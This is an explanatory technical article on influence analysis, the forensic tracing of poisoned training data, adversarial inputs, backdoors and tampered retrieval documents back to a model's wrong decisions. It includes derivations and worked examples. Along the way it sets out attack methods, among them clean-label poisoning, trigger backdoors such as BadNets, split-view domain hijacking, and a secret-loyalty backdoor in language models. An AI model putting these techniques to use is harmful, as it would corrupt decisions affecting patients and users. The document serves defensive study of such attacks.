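# Influence analysis: tracing poisoned data and adversarial inputs through machine-learning decisions

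## What influence analysis measures and how manipulated data reaches a decision

Influence analysis estimates how much a piece of data changed a machine-learning system's decision. Security analysts use it after a wrong decision to find the manipulated training records, documents or inputs that caused it. They also use it before any attack to find records that a system depends on too heavily. The methods come from statistics, machine learning, databases and computer security, and there is no single standard procedure. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of methods for training data, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe the aim as dividing credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples.

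Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict the weekly dose from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines. They then added enough fabricated records to make up 20 percent of the training data. With one common type of model, half of the patients' predicted doses changed by 139 percent or more, and a tenth changed by 359 percent or more. When only 8 percent of the records were fabricated, half of the predicted doses still changed by 75 percent or more.

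Suppose a clinic had relied on such a model. For a patient who should get 30 mg a week, a 139 percent increase would raise the recommended dose to about 72 mg. The prescriber would see only this number. The error could come from the patient's record, from training data that someone had tampered with, or, if the system consults reference documents, from a false dosing table. To find the source, an analyst looks for the piece of data that, if it had been different, would have kept the recommendation at 30 mg.

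### Models, training and the counterfactual

A model is a function from inputs to outputs, and its parameters are the numbers that determine that function. In the warfarin model, each feature of the patient has a weight, and the predicted dose is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small, where the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers. Jagielski and colleagues used the average squared error and, in most of their models, added a penalty on large weights. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A neural network may have millions of parameters or far more, and it is trained in many small steps, each in a direction that should lower the loss.

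Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate influence with a single bad record that tilts a fitted line. In a smaller version of their example, a model with one parameter, w, predicts y = wx. Training on four records with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 2, 4, 6, 8 gives w = 2 and a loss of zero. Adding a fifth record with x = 5 and y = 1.2 lowers the best value of w to 1.2, so the prediction at x = 4 falls from 8 to 4.8. Removing the fifth record would raise that prediction by 3.2, which is the record's influence on it.

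Training settles at w = 1.2 because the gradients cancel there. The squared error on the fifth record has a slope of +48 with respect to w, and the slopes for the other four records add up to −48, so no small change in w improves the fit. Without the fifth record, only the −48 remains, and training raises w back to 2. Influence functions, the best-known way to estimate influence without retraining, use these gradients and the curvature of the loss.

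Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the general question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if it had never had this training point? Write θ̂ for the parameters after training on everything, θ̂₋z for the parameters after training on everything except record z, and L for the loss on the case under investigation. Then

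$$\text{influence of } z = L(\text{case}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(\text{case}, \hat\theta).$$

The analyst measures the change in a target quantity, such as the loss, a score or the margin to a threshold. A record's influence can also vary with the model design, the random seed and the other training records, because all of these affect the retrained model.

The sign of an influence score depends on the convention and on the answer used to calculate the loss. In the formula above, a positive value means that removing the record raises the loss, so the record was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd follow that convention, but the central score in Koh and Liang is positive when giving a record more weight raises the loss. A poisoned record that supports a wrong decision looks helpful if the analyst calculates the loss against the model's answer, and harmful if the analyst uses the correct answer.

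Removing records one at a time can badly understate an attacker's effect. If the example contains two copies of the bad record, w drops to 0.9. Removing one copy raises w by only 0.3 because the other remains, while removing both raises it by 1.1. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the combined effect group influence, and it matters because poisoning usually involves many similar records.

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that bad data cannot easily distort. Frank Hampel's influence curve of 1974 described how an estimate shifts when a tiny amount of data is added at a given value, and in 1977 R. Dennis Cook measured how far removing one observation moves a fitted regression. In ordinary least squares, one sufficiently extreme record can move the parameters by any amount. (In the example, a fifth record with y = −122 would give w = −10.) Koh and Liang applied the technique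 to modern machine learning in 2017, using approximations that avoid its most demanding calculations. They also used it to design barely visible changes to training images that flip a model's predictions, so attackers can use the method too.

### Three routes to a wrong decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides a model's life into a training stage, which produces the parameters, and a deployment stage, in which the model handles new data. An attacker can act at either stage.

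In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training records. This changes the parameters that training produces, and every later decision depends on those parameters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by the words in them. The attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate emails. Training on these messages, labelled "spam", makes the filter give higher spam scores to legitimate emails with the same words. Deleting the attacker's messages afterwards doesn't correct the scores until someone retrains the filter.

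Systems that retrain continually on outside data are the easiest to attack. Vassilev and colleagues list real incidents, including the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day in 2016, and a campaign of millions of emails against Gmail's spam filter.

An adversarial input is an item that an attacker has altered so that the model misjudges it, without any change to the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using sophisticated optimisation.

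Such an attack leaves no trace in the training data, because training had ended before the attacker did anything. The same parameters might well have classified the unaltered page correctly. Influence scores alone do not reveal this. Some training records always have the highest influence on a given prediction, so an analyst who ranks the training set will get a list of top records even though none were poisoned. Removing enough of them might even reverse the decision, but that would not show that anyone had tampered with them. The useful counterfactual test is to restore the original page, run the same model on it and compare the two outputs.

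In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a knowledge base for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can poison it, changing the answer without altering the model's parameters or the question. For example, if someone changed 3 mg to 30 mg on a dosing page that a hospital's AI assistant retrieved, the assistant could give a dangerous answer.

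The document may also contain instructions. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the security weaknesses of such systems to this. The analyst tests a document's influence by running the system again without it, which takes far less computation than retraining.

An attacker who controls the training code or supplies a tampered model can set the parameters directly. No record in the training set or the knowledge base then accounts for the fault, so a search for influential data will not find its source.

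### Dirty-label, clean-label and backdoor poisoning

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks into those that alter labels (the recorded answers), those that alter inputs, and those that alter both.

In dirty-label poisoning, the recorded answer is wrong for the input. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker swaps the answers and leaves the inputs unchanged. In the more elaborate warfarin attack, an algorithm adjusted both the features and the recorded dose of each fabricated patient to make the model's errors as large as possible. A reviewer who knows the subject has some chance of catching a dirty label because the answer does not fit the record.

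Clean-label poisoning removes that chance. It suits attackers who can submit data but cannot label it, as with malware samples, where antivirus software often supplies the label. Goldblum and colleagues explain an attack on image classifiers that Shafahi and others published in 2018. The attacker chooses a target image, x_t, that the model should get wrong, and a base class into which it should fall. The attacker then takes an ordinary, correctly labelled image of the base class, x_b, and searches for an altered version x that minimises

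$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - x_b\|^2,$$

where f converts an image into the internal features on which the classifier bases its decision. The first term brings the altered image close to the target in feature space. The second keeps it close to the original in its pixels, so that it still looks like its label, and β sets the balance between the two. After training on enough such images, the model assigns the whole neighbourhood to the base class, target included. Nobody needs to touch the target image.

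The attack works best against victims who build on a public pre-trained model, whose features the attacker can calculate in advance. Goldblum and colleagues also cite tests in which it was brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's model design and training settings.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a trigger. BadNets, which Gu and others published in 2017, was the first such attack. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. Training linked the patch to that class, so the model then assigned any image with the patch to it. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Some backdoors are also clean-label attacks, so the categories overlap.

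A backdoor therefore needs both a poisoned training set and a triggered input. A clean model has no special response to the patch, and a poisoned model can classify ordinary images normally. Routine testing may miss the fault because the test images carry no trigger. An analyst can run two counterfactual tests, removing the trigger from the input and retraining without the poisoned records, and each should reverse the bad decision on its own. Removing the trigger is quick, but it leaves the model vulnerable to the next triggered image.

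### Feature attribution and anomaly detection

People sometimes confuse influence analysis with feature attribution, which identifies the parts of an input that mattered to an output. For text, the result is often a heatmap over the words. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts such heatmaps with influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training examples. Because feature attribution takes the model as given, it might show that one gene variant accounted for most of the recommended 72 mg dose, but it could not explain why the model gave that variant so much weight. Influence analysis might trace that weight to a batch of fabricated patients who all carried the variant. The two methods complement each other when a model has a backdoor, because attribution may identify the patch in the input, while influence analysis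 may identify the training records that gave the patch its effect.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual data, but unusual data does not necessarily affect the model. For example, adding a record with x = 50 and y = 100 to the four clean records in the earlier example leaves w at exactly 2. The new record is far from the others, but it lies on the same line. Conversely, clean-label poisons each look like ordinary members of their class, but together they can decide the outcome for the target.

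High influence also doesn't show bad intent. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that anomalous training data also comes from measurement errors, labelling mistakes and rare but genuine cases. If only one patient in the training set has an uncommon combination of genes, a good model would depend heavily on that patient's record when assessing the next patient with a similar combination.

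## Choosing the decision to explain and the records to keep

An influence score refers to one output, so the analyst must first choose which output to explain. Often this is a mistake the model has made. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that traces such mistakes back to poisoned training data. The system starts from a "misclassification event", meaning the exact input and the wrong label the model gave it.

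A failed test gives the analyst many wrong decisions at once. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in routine measures such as accuracy, according to a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. For a broad fault like this, the analyst can explain the total loss over all the failed cases. If the attacker had a single target, the total would hide that case, so the analyst should explain it alone.

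A planned audit may begin without a known error, so the auditor has to name a behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking a language model for secret loyalty to a particular person. The number to explain might then be how often the model praises that person across a fixed set of questions.

### The target quantity

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) allows the target quantity to be any function of the model's output and, where needed, the correct answer. The usual choices are the loss and the output itself, such as the probability of a class. An analyst can also use the resulting action or the margin, which is the distance from the score to the threshold for action.

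These measures can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an email filter blocks any message with a spam probability of 0.90 or more. An analyst retrains it without a suspect batch of records and looks at three legitimate emails. The loss on each email is −ln(1 − p), where p is its spam probability.

| Email | Spam probability | Change in loss | Margin to threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
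| A | 0.85 → 0.30 | −1.54 | −0.05 → −0.60 | delivered → delivered |
| B | 0.91 → 0.89 | −0.20 | +0.01 → −0.01 | blocked → delivered |
| C | 0.999 → 0.990 | −2.30 | +0.099 → +0.090 | blocked → blocked |

The probability changes most for email A and the loss changes most for email C, but the outcome differs only for email B, whose score barely moves.

For a single decision between two classes, the choice between loss, probability and margin matters less than the table suggests. Exact retraining would rank the training records in the same order by all three, because the loss on a legitimate email rises whenever its spam probability rises. The choice does matter when the analyst adds up scores over several decisions, because emails like C would dominate a total of losses. It also matters when there are more than two classes, because the loss then depends only on the probability of the correct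 class, whereas the decision depends on the gap between the two leading classes.

The action causes the harm, but gradient methods can't use it as their target. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes the action, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A reasonable approach is to calculate influence on the margin, then retrain without the top-ranked records and see whether the action changes.

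### What the analyst must hold

Shan and colleagues assume that the investigator works for the model's owner or a trusted third party. Such an investigator has the model's parameters and design, the training pipeline, the training data, and the exact input and output. Most investigators will lack at least one of these, and what they lack determines which methods they can use.

The input and output are the easiest items to save, but a compressed copy of an image may have lost the small alterations that fooled the model, and a log entry that reads only "blocked" records the action but not how close the decision was. Without the original input, the analyst can't replay the decision and has to test the model with similar inputs instead, as in an audit.

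Losing the training set limits influence analysis the most because it leaves no records to score. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies what outsiders can do with partial access to a model, but it assumes full access to the training data throughout. Without that data, researchers usually turn to membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training set. In a simple version, the analyst checks whether the model's loss on that record is below a threshold. This may support a suspicion about a document the analyst already has, but it won't find an unknown one or measure influence.

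Outsiders often lack access to a language model's training data. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) notes that Meta released the weights of Llama 3 without the training data. Developers have commercial, privacy and legal reasons to withhold such data. One compromise is for the developer to run the analysis and return only the source of each influential record, such as a book title or a website.

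An auditor who has the weights but no training data can still search for a backdoor trigger. Hughes and colleagues tested this on roughly 800 language models they had poisoned. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each string where the trigger had appeared in training, and a real auditor would have neither advantage. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger.

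The analyst needs the training set exactly as it was after filtering and other processing. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the pages may have changed since training. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in three other countries, describes "split-view poisoning", in which attackers buy expired domains that a public dataset still points to and replace the content. Attackers can often control enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60.

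### Levels of access to the model

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, all of which include the training data. An analyst with the training algorithm can retrain on different subsets and measure how much a record contributed. An analyst with checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training, can follow each record's effect through the run.

With only the final model, neither is possible. Wei and colleagues therefore change the question from how much a record contributed to how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their reference test continues training from the final parameters twice, once with all the data and once without record i:

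$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[g(\text{case}, \theta_{\text{without } i}) - g(\text{case}, \theta_{\text{all}})\right],$$

where g is the target quantity and the average is over random choices such as the order of the records. The run with all the data is needed because most neural networks haven't fully settled when training stops, so further training would change the output anyway.

For a security analyst, asking which records created a backdoor can give a different answer from asking what changes when training continues without them. NIST reports that some backdoors survive when a user trains a poisoned model further on new data. If ordinary records do nothing to undo a backdoor, continued training without the poisoned records may leave it in place, and those records will look unimportant even though they caused it.

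Analysts without the target model's weights can train a proxy, a substitute model, on the same data and calculate influence using the proxy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, proxies of the same general design as the target gave good approximations, even when they differed from it in size. Proxies of a randomly chosen different design failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's answers. The general design is therefore worth finding out, even if the developer won't disclose the details. Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from untrained models, which could give an analyst with little computing power a rough first pass.

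Some services return only answers, without probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks access to the weights above access to probabilities, and both above plain queries. With plain queries, an analyst can see whether a decision changes but often not how close it came to changing. The weights are worth keeping even if the owner could retrain the model, because the new model may not repeat the error.

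Three other kinds of record connect the model to the rest of the decision pipeline:

- **The source of each training record.** Without it, the analyst may still identify the poisoned records but can't say which supplier or server they came through.
- **The processing code.** Without it, the analyst can score the processed records but can't tell whether a bad value arrived from outside or arose during processing.
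- **The retrieved documents.** Without the versions that the system used, the analyst can't repeat the answer with one document removed. Testing the current versions may miss a page that the attacker has since restored.

### Official guidance on data provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The joint guidance recommends that operators log the path data takes through an AI system in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can rewrite an entry unnoticed. The organisation should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. A permanently cropped or resized image should have a separate entry that documents the change. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the guidance calls for aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

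A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. NSA and its partners ask dataset compilers to attach a hash to each item, and ask users to discard any downloaded item that doesn't match its hash. NIST recommends the same check to guard against hijacked domains. It also suggests protecting a dataset's provenance and integrity after cleaning.

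A matching hash shows only that the item hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. If the item was already poisoned by then, it will pass every later check. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, and the joint guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia by editing it just before a snapshot. Pages collected by crawling the web may have no trusted original to hash. The guidance advises organisations that can't vet such data themselves to avoid it until better safeguards exist.

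The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* also covers record-keeping. According to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, developers should record how they obtained public training data, for example by noting each page's address and the date and time of collection. They should also release hashes of model components and log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model. This log would help an analyst rule out a changed instruction as the cause before searching the training data.

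A retraining test also needs the training code, its settings and the random seeds, and tracing influence through training needs checkpoints. The operator has to decide before training starts to save these.

### Poisoning, adversarial input or ordinary error

Before calculating influence over a whole training set, the analyst should check whether the training data is a likely cause of the errors. The timing of the errors gives a first clue. The joint guidance associates gradual changes in performance with data drift, in which real-world data comes to differ from the training data, and abrupt changes with an attack. This test is weak, because a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, one of the guidance's examples of drift, would cause a sudden change with no attacker involved. An attacker could also add poisoned records slowly.

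Undoing a suspicious alteration should reverse the decision whether the cause is an adversarial input or a backdoor, so this test can't distinguish them. Copying the alteration onto other inputs is more informative, because a backdoor trigger will often work on many of them, while an alteration calculated for one image often won't. But an alteration that works widely doesn't prove poisoning. NIST mentions a universal attack on a commercial malware detector that involved no poisoning.

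The analyst can also run the input through an earlier version of the model, trained before the suspect data arrived. If that version makes the same mistake, the suspect data wasn't needed to cause it. If it gets the input right, the suspect data still may not be the cause, because an adversarial input made for one model may fail on another.

The hardest case is an unaltered input that the model gets wrong, which could be an ordinary error or the result of clean-label poisoning aimed at that input. In section 10 of their paper, Shan and colleagues use the first round of their traceback method to tell these apart. The method divides the training data into two clusters and approximately removes each one's influence on the model in turn, which takes much less computation than retraining. Ordinary errors and adversarial inputs both depend on fine details of the model, so removing the influence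 of any large part of the data should change the wrong answer. A poisoned decision depends on the poisoned records, so it should remain when the cluster removed contains only clean ones. If the answer changes whichever cluster is removed, the method classifies the event as something other than poisoning and stops.

The researchers tested this on four kinds of adversarial attack across five datasets, with 100 altered inputs for each combination of attack and dataset, and on 100 ordinary errors per task. The method misclassified none of these as poisoning.

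That result is encouraging, but the ordinary errors were a random sample of the models' mistakes. If a careless supplier had consistently mislabelled a batch of records, the batch would probably behave like poison in this test, because the error would persist until the model forgot that batch. The test can also wrongly rule out poisoning if the poisoned records end up spread across both clusters, because forgetting either cluster may then change the answer.

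Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs an error so that the traceback leads to an innocent data provider. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they didn't test this. They advise against blaming anyone without reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person.

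## Calculating the influence of training examples on one model

For a training set of a million records, retraining without each record in turn would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from the model already trained.

### Deriving the influence function

Write θ for the list of the model's p parameters and z₁, …, zₙ for the training records. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

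$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Removing a record is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus works with gradual ones. Koh and Liang therefore give one record, z, a small extra weight ε and consider how the best parameters shift:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right].$$

This is the existing model when ε = 0. Record z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes the record.

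At a minimum, all the slopes are zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. The equation holds for every small ε, so the rate at which its left side changes with ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 this gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

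H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of R with p rows and p columns. Each entry is how fast one slope changes as one parameter changes. The extra weight on z pushes the slopes away from zero, and multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the shift in the parameters that brings them back. This shift is small where R curves steeply and large where R is nearly flat, because moving the parameters there barely affects the loss on the other records.

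Multiplying by −1/n turns this rate into an estimate of what removal would do:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the change in the target quantity g is its slope with respect to the parameters times the change in the parameters:

$$I(z) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla g(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx g(\hat\theta_{-z}) - g(\hat\theta).$$

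The superscript ⊤ means that the two lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and the products added.

As before, a positive score means that removing the record would raise the target quantity, so if g is the spam score of a wrongly blocked email, the records responsible have negative scores. Multiplying Koh and Liang's score by −1/n converts it to this convention.

The same reasoning applies to a record that an attacker altered rather than added. Replacing z with a corrected version z′ moves weight from z to z′, so the difference between their gradients, ∇L(z, θ̂) − ∇L(z′, θ̂), replaces the single gradient in the formula.

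The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, that R curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the minimum. Linear and logistic regression can satisfy all three assumptions, but most neural networks don't.

### A worked example with four records

Suppose a system predicts a score of θx for each case and approves the case if the score is at least 1.5. Training records have the form (x, y), where y is the recorded score. Three records are honest, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and an attacker adds a fourth, (4, 0). The loss is the squared error, (θx − y)².

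The least-squares estimate θ̂ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 14/30, or 0.467. A case with x = 2 gets a score of 0.933, and the system declines it. The analyst needs three numbers to estimate what would happen without the fourth record.

- **The gradient on the poisoned record** is 2x(θ̂x − y) = 2 × 4 × 1.867 = 14.93.
- **The curvature** of each record's squared error is 2x². These add up to 60 over the four records, so the average, H, is 15.
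- **The slope of the target quantity**, the score at x = 2, is 2, because the score is 2θ.

The estimated change in θ is 14.93 / (4 × 15) = 0.249, which takes it from 0.467 to 0.716. The estimated change in the score is twice that, 0.498, which takes it from 0.933 to 1.43. This is still below 1.5, so by this estimate, removing the attacker's record would not change the decision. But retraining on the three honest records gives θ = 1 and a score of 2.0, and the system approves the case. An analyst who relied on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the attacker's record did not cause the refusal.

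The formula underestimates the change in θ because it divides by the total curvature of all four records, which is 60, and the poisoned record contributes 32 of that. Removing the poisoned record leaves a curvature of 28. The pull of 14.93 from the other three records therefore moves θ by 14.93/28 = 0.533, whereas the formula gives 14.93/60 = 0.249.

Statisticians call a record's share of the curvature its leverage. In this model the leverage is x² divided by the sum of all the x², which for the poisoned record is 16/30. Dividing the estimated change by one minus the leverage corrects the error:

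$$\frac{0.249}{1 - 16/30} = 0.533, \qquad 0.467 + 0.533 = 1.$$

The corrected estimate equals the retrained value exactly. The same correction works for all four records:

| Record removed | Leverage | Estimated change in the score at x = 2 | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.03 | −0.036 | −0.037 |
| (2, 2) | 0.13 | −0.142 | −0.164 |
| (3, 3) | 0.30 | −0.320 | −0.457 |
| (4, 0) | 0.53 | +0.498 | +1.067 |

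The uncorrected estimates rank the records correctly and have the right signs, but their magnitudes are too small, especially for the poisoned record. This is a general weakness in security work, because an attacker who wants one record to have a large influence has reason to give it high leverage.

In a linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With one parameter and 1,000 records, the average leverage is 0.001, so the correction for a typical record is negligible. The correction can be large for a group of records. If the attacker adds two copies of (4, 0), the fit drops to 0.304. Adding the two influence estimates predicts a fit of 0.516 after both copies are removed, and correcting each copy for its own leverage raises this only to 0.629, while retraining without them gives 1. The exact answer requires the leverage of the two copies together, 32/46, so the analyst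 has to know which records belong together before making the correction.

In this example, the estimate needs no adjustment if the poisoned record is corrected rather than removed. If the true value at x = 4 is 4, the gradient on the corrected record is −17.07, which differs from the gradient on the poisoned record by 32. The estimated change in θ is 32/60 = 0.533, which is exact because changing y does not change the curvature.

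These results are exact because the curvature of the squared error doesn't change with θ. A similar correction for logistic regression dates from 1981, but it is only approximate because the curvature there does change with θ. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on this correction to handle neural networks.

### What changes in a neural network

The Hessian of a neural network is too large to store in practice. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries and would take up about 60 petabytes. Forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with p parameters and n training examples takes on the order of np² + p³ operations.

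Analysts save a lot of work by first multiplying H⁻¹ by the gradient of the target quantity, which gives a single list of p numbers for the decision. They then take the dot product of this list with the gradient of each training record. Explaining one decision this way takes one calculation with the Hessian, however many records there are.

Many combinations of parameters also give a neural network the same outputs, so the loss surface is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Because training usually stops short of a minimum, the surface may curve downwards in places. Koh and Liang deal with this by damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. Most later methods also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which is calculated by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θ̂. G never has downward curvature, so G + λI,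 where I is the identity matrix, always has an inverse.

Damping changes what the score measures. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues adopt an interpretation that Bae and others proposed in 2022, in which the formula estimates what happens if someone adjusts the finished model to fit record z better or worse, with a penalty for changing its outputs on the training data or moving its parameters far. Like the continued-training test of Wei and colleagues, the score then measures the finished model's sensitivity to a record rather than the record's contribution to training. If a poisoned record early in training led the network to organise its internal features differently, the score could miss that effect.

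The practical methods differ mainly in how they handle the curvature and the training gradients.

### Approximating the curvature

Koh and Liang's method of 2017 never builds the Hessian. For any vector v, software can calculate one record's contribution to the product Hv in about the time it takes to calculate that record's gradient. Repeated products of this kind are enough to find H⁻¹v. One technique, conjugate gradients, uses the whole training set at every step. A faster one uses a single random record at each step and updates a running estimate s:

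$$s \leftarrow v + (I - H_i)\, s,$$

where H_i is the curvature of the loss on that record. The loss has to be scaled down first so that no curvature exceeds 1. With a single curvature of 0.75 and v = 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.313 and 1.328, and settles at 1/0.75 = 1.333.

For a digit classifier trained on 55,000 images, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, so they drew fewer samples than there were training images. The method uses the full curvature, so the only error is from sampling, but the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each new decision. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Before their work, the largest models anyone had analysed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

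Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats layers as independent, which leaves one block of the curvature matrix for each layer. Even so, a layer of GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its block has 5.6 trillion entries.

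In a layer's gradient, the slope for the weight that connects an input to an output is the value of that input times the slope of the loss at that output. If inputs and output slopes vary independently, two small tables can replace the block, one for the inputs and one for the output slopes. For the GPT-2 layer, the two tables have 10 million entries in total. The independence assumption is rough, so EK-FAC takes only the main directions from the tables and remeasures the curvature along each one.

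The analyst fits the tables once for a model and uses them for every decision. Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every candidate training record. Grosse and colleagues processed dozens of decisions together so that they could use each gradient for all of them. They also tried limiting the candidates to passages that shared words with the case. This shortcut is risky in an investigation because a poisoned record might share few words with the output it affects.

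EK-FAC omits the curvature that links different layers, and Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tests the effect of leaving out attention on a model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers analysed. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, which the paper describes as tolerable for large models.

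### Leaving the curvature out

TracIn, which Pruthi and others published in 2020, replaces the Hessian with a history of the training run. When training takes a step on record z with learning rate η, it shifts the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), which changes the target quantity by about −η∇g(θ)⊤∇L(z, θ). Reversing the sign gives the effect of skipping that step. The full method would add this up over every step that used z. In practice, analysts use a set of saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_T:

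$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t \, \nabla g(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

TracIn doesn't require inverting the Hessian, and unlike methods that use only the final model, it can detect a record that mattered early in training. It requires computing one gradient per record at each checkpoint. Its sum over checkpoints leaves out how skipping one training step would change all the later steps.

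In the four-record example, leaving out the curvature would only rescale the scores, because the model has one parameter. With many parameters, leaving it out can change the ranking and even the signs. Koh and Liang show this with a classifier that tells images of the digit 7 from images of the digit 1. When they left out the curvature, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. Many of those images were harmful, but they appeared helpful because pixel values are never negative.

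The simplest version calculates the same product from the final parameters alone. Researchers still use it when they need only a rough ranking. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the curvature to filter a fine-tuning dataset of nearly a million examples.

### Compressing the gradients

Recalculating millions of training gradients for each new batch of decisions is slow, and a large network's gradients are too big to store in full. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, stores a compressed version of each gradient. It approximates the network as a linear function of its parameters near θ̂. This approximation behaves like a logistic regression whose features for each record are the slopes of the model's output with respect to the parameters. A random projection shrinks each list of slopes to k numbers by taking k random weighted sums,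 which preserves the dot products between lists on average. TRAK then applies a version of the influence formula for logistic regression to the shortened lists and combines the results from several trained models.

Each of these steps adds error. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines them in simulations that compare training records identical to the case under investigation with unrelated ones. The identical records had much larger true influence, but the gap between the two groups' TRAK scores narrowed as the projection became smaller. With strong compression, some identical records scored below some unrelated ones. An investigator who compresses too much could therefore find unrelated records at the top of the list.

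Using more numbers per record gives better scores but takes more storage, and the matrix that holds the curvature grows with the square of how many are used. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces both the storage and the size of the matrix. It builds on LoGRA, a 2024 method that projects the gradient of each layer down to a small table. LoRIF approximates each table by the product of one column and one row. A 32 by 32 table has 1,024 entries, while the column and row that approximate it have 64 in total.

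To shrink the curvature matrix, LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients are strongest. Write q for the compressed gradient of the decision and t for that of a training record. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left( q^\top t \; - \; \sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2 + \lambda}\, q_k t_k \right),$$

where q_k and t_k are the parts of the two gradients that lie along direction k, and σ_k² is the curvature in that direction. The first term is the plain product of the two gradients. The sum then takes away most of what comes from directions with high curvature, where the rest of the training data holds the model in place. If r is zero, the score has no curvature correction at all.

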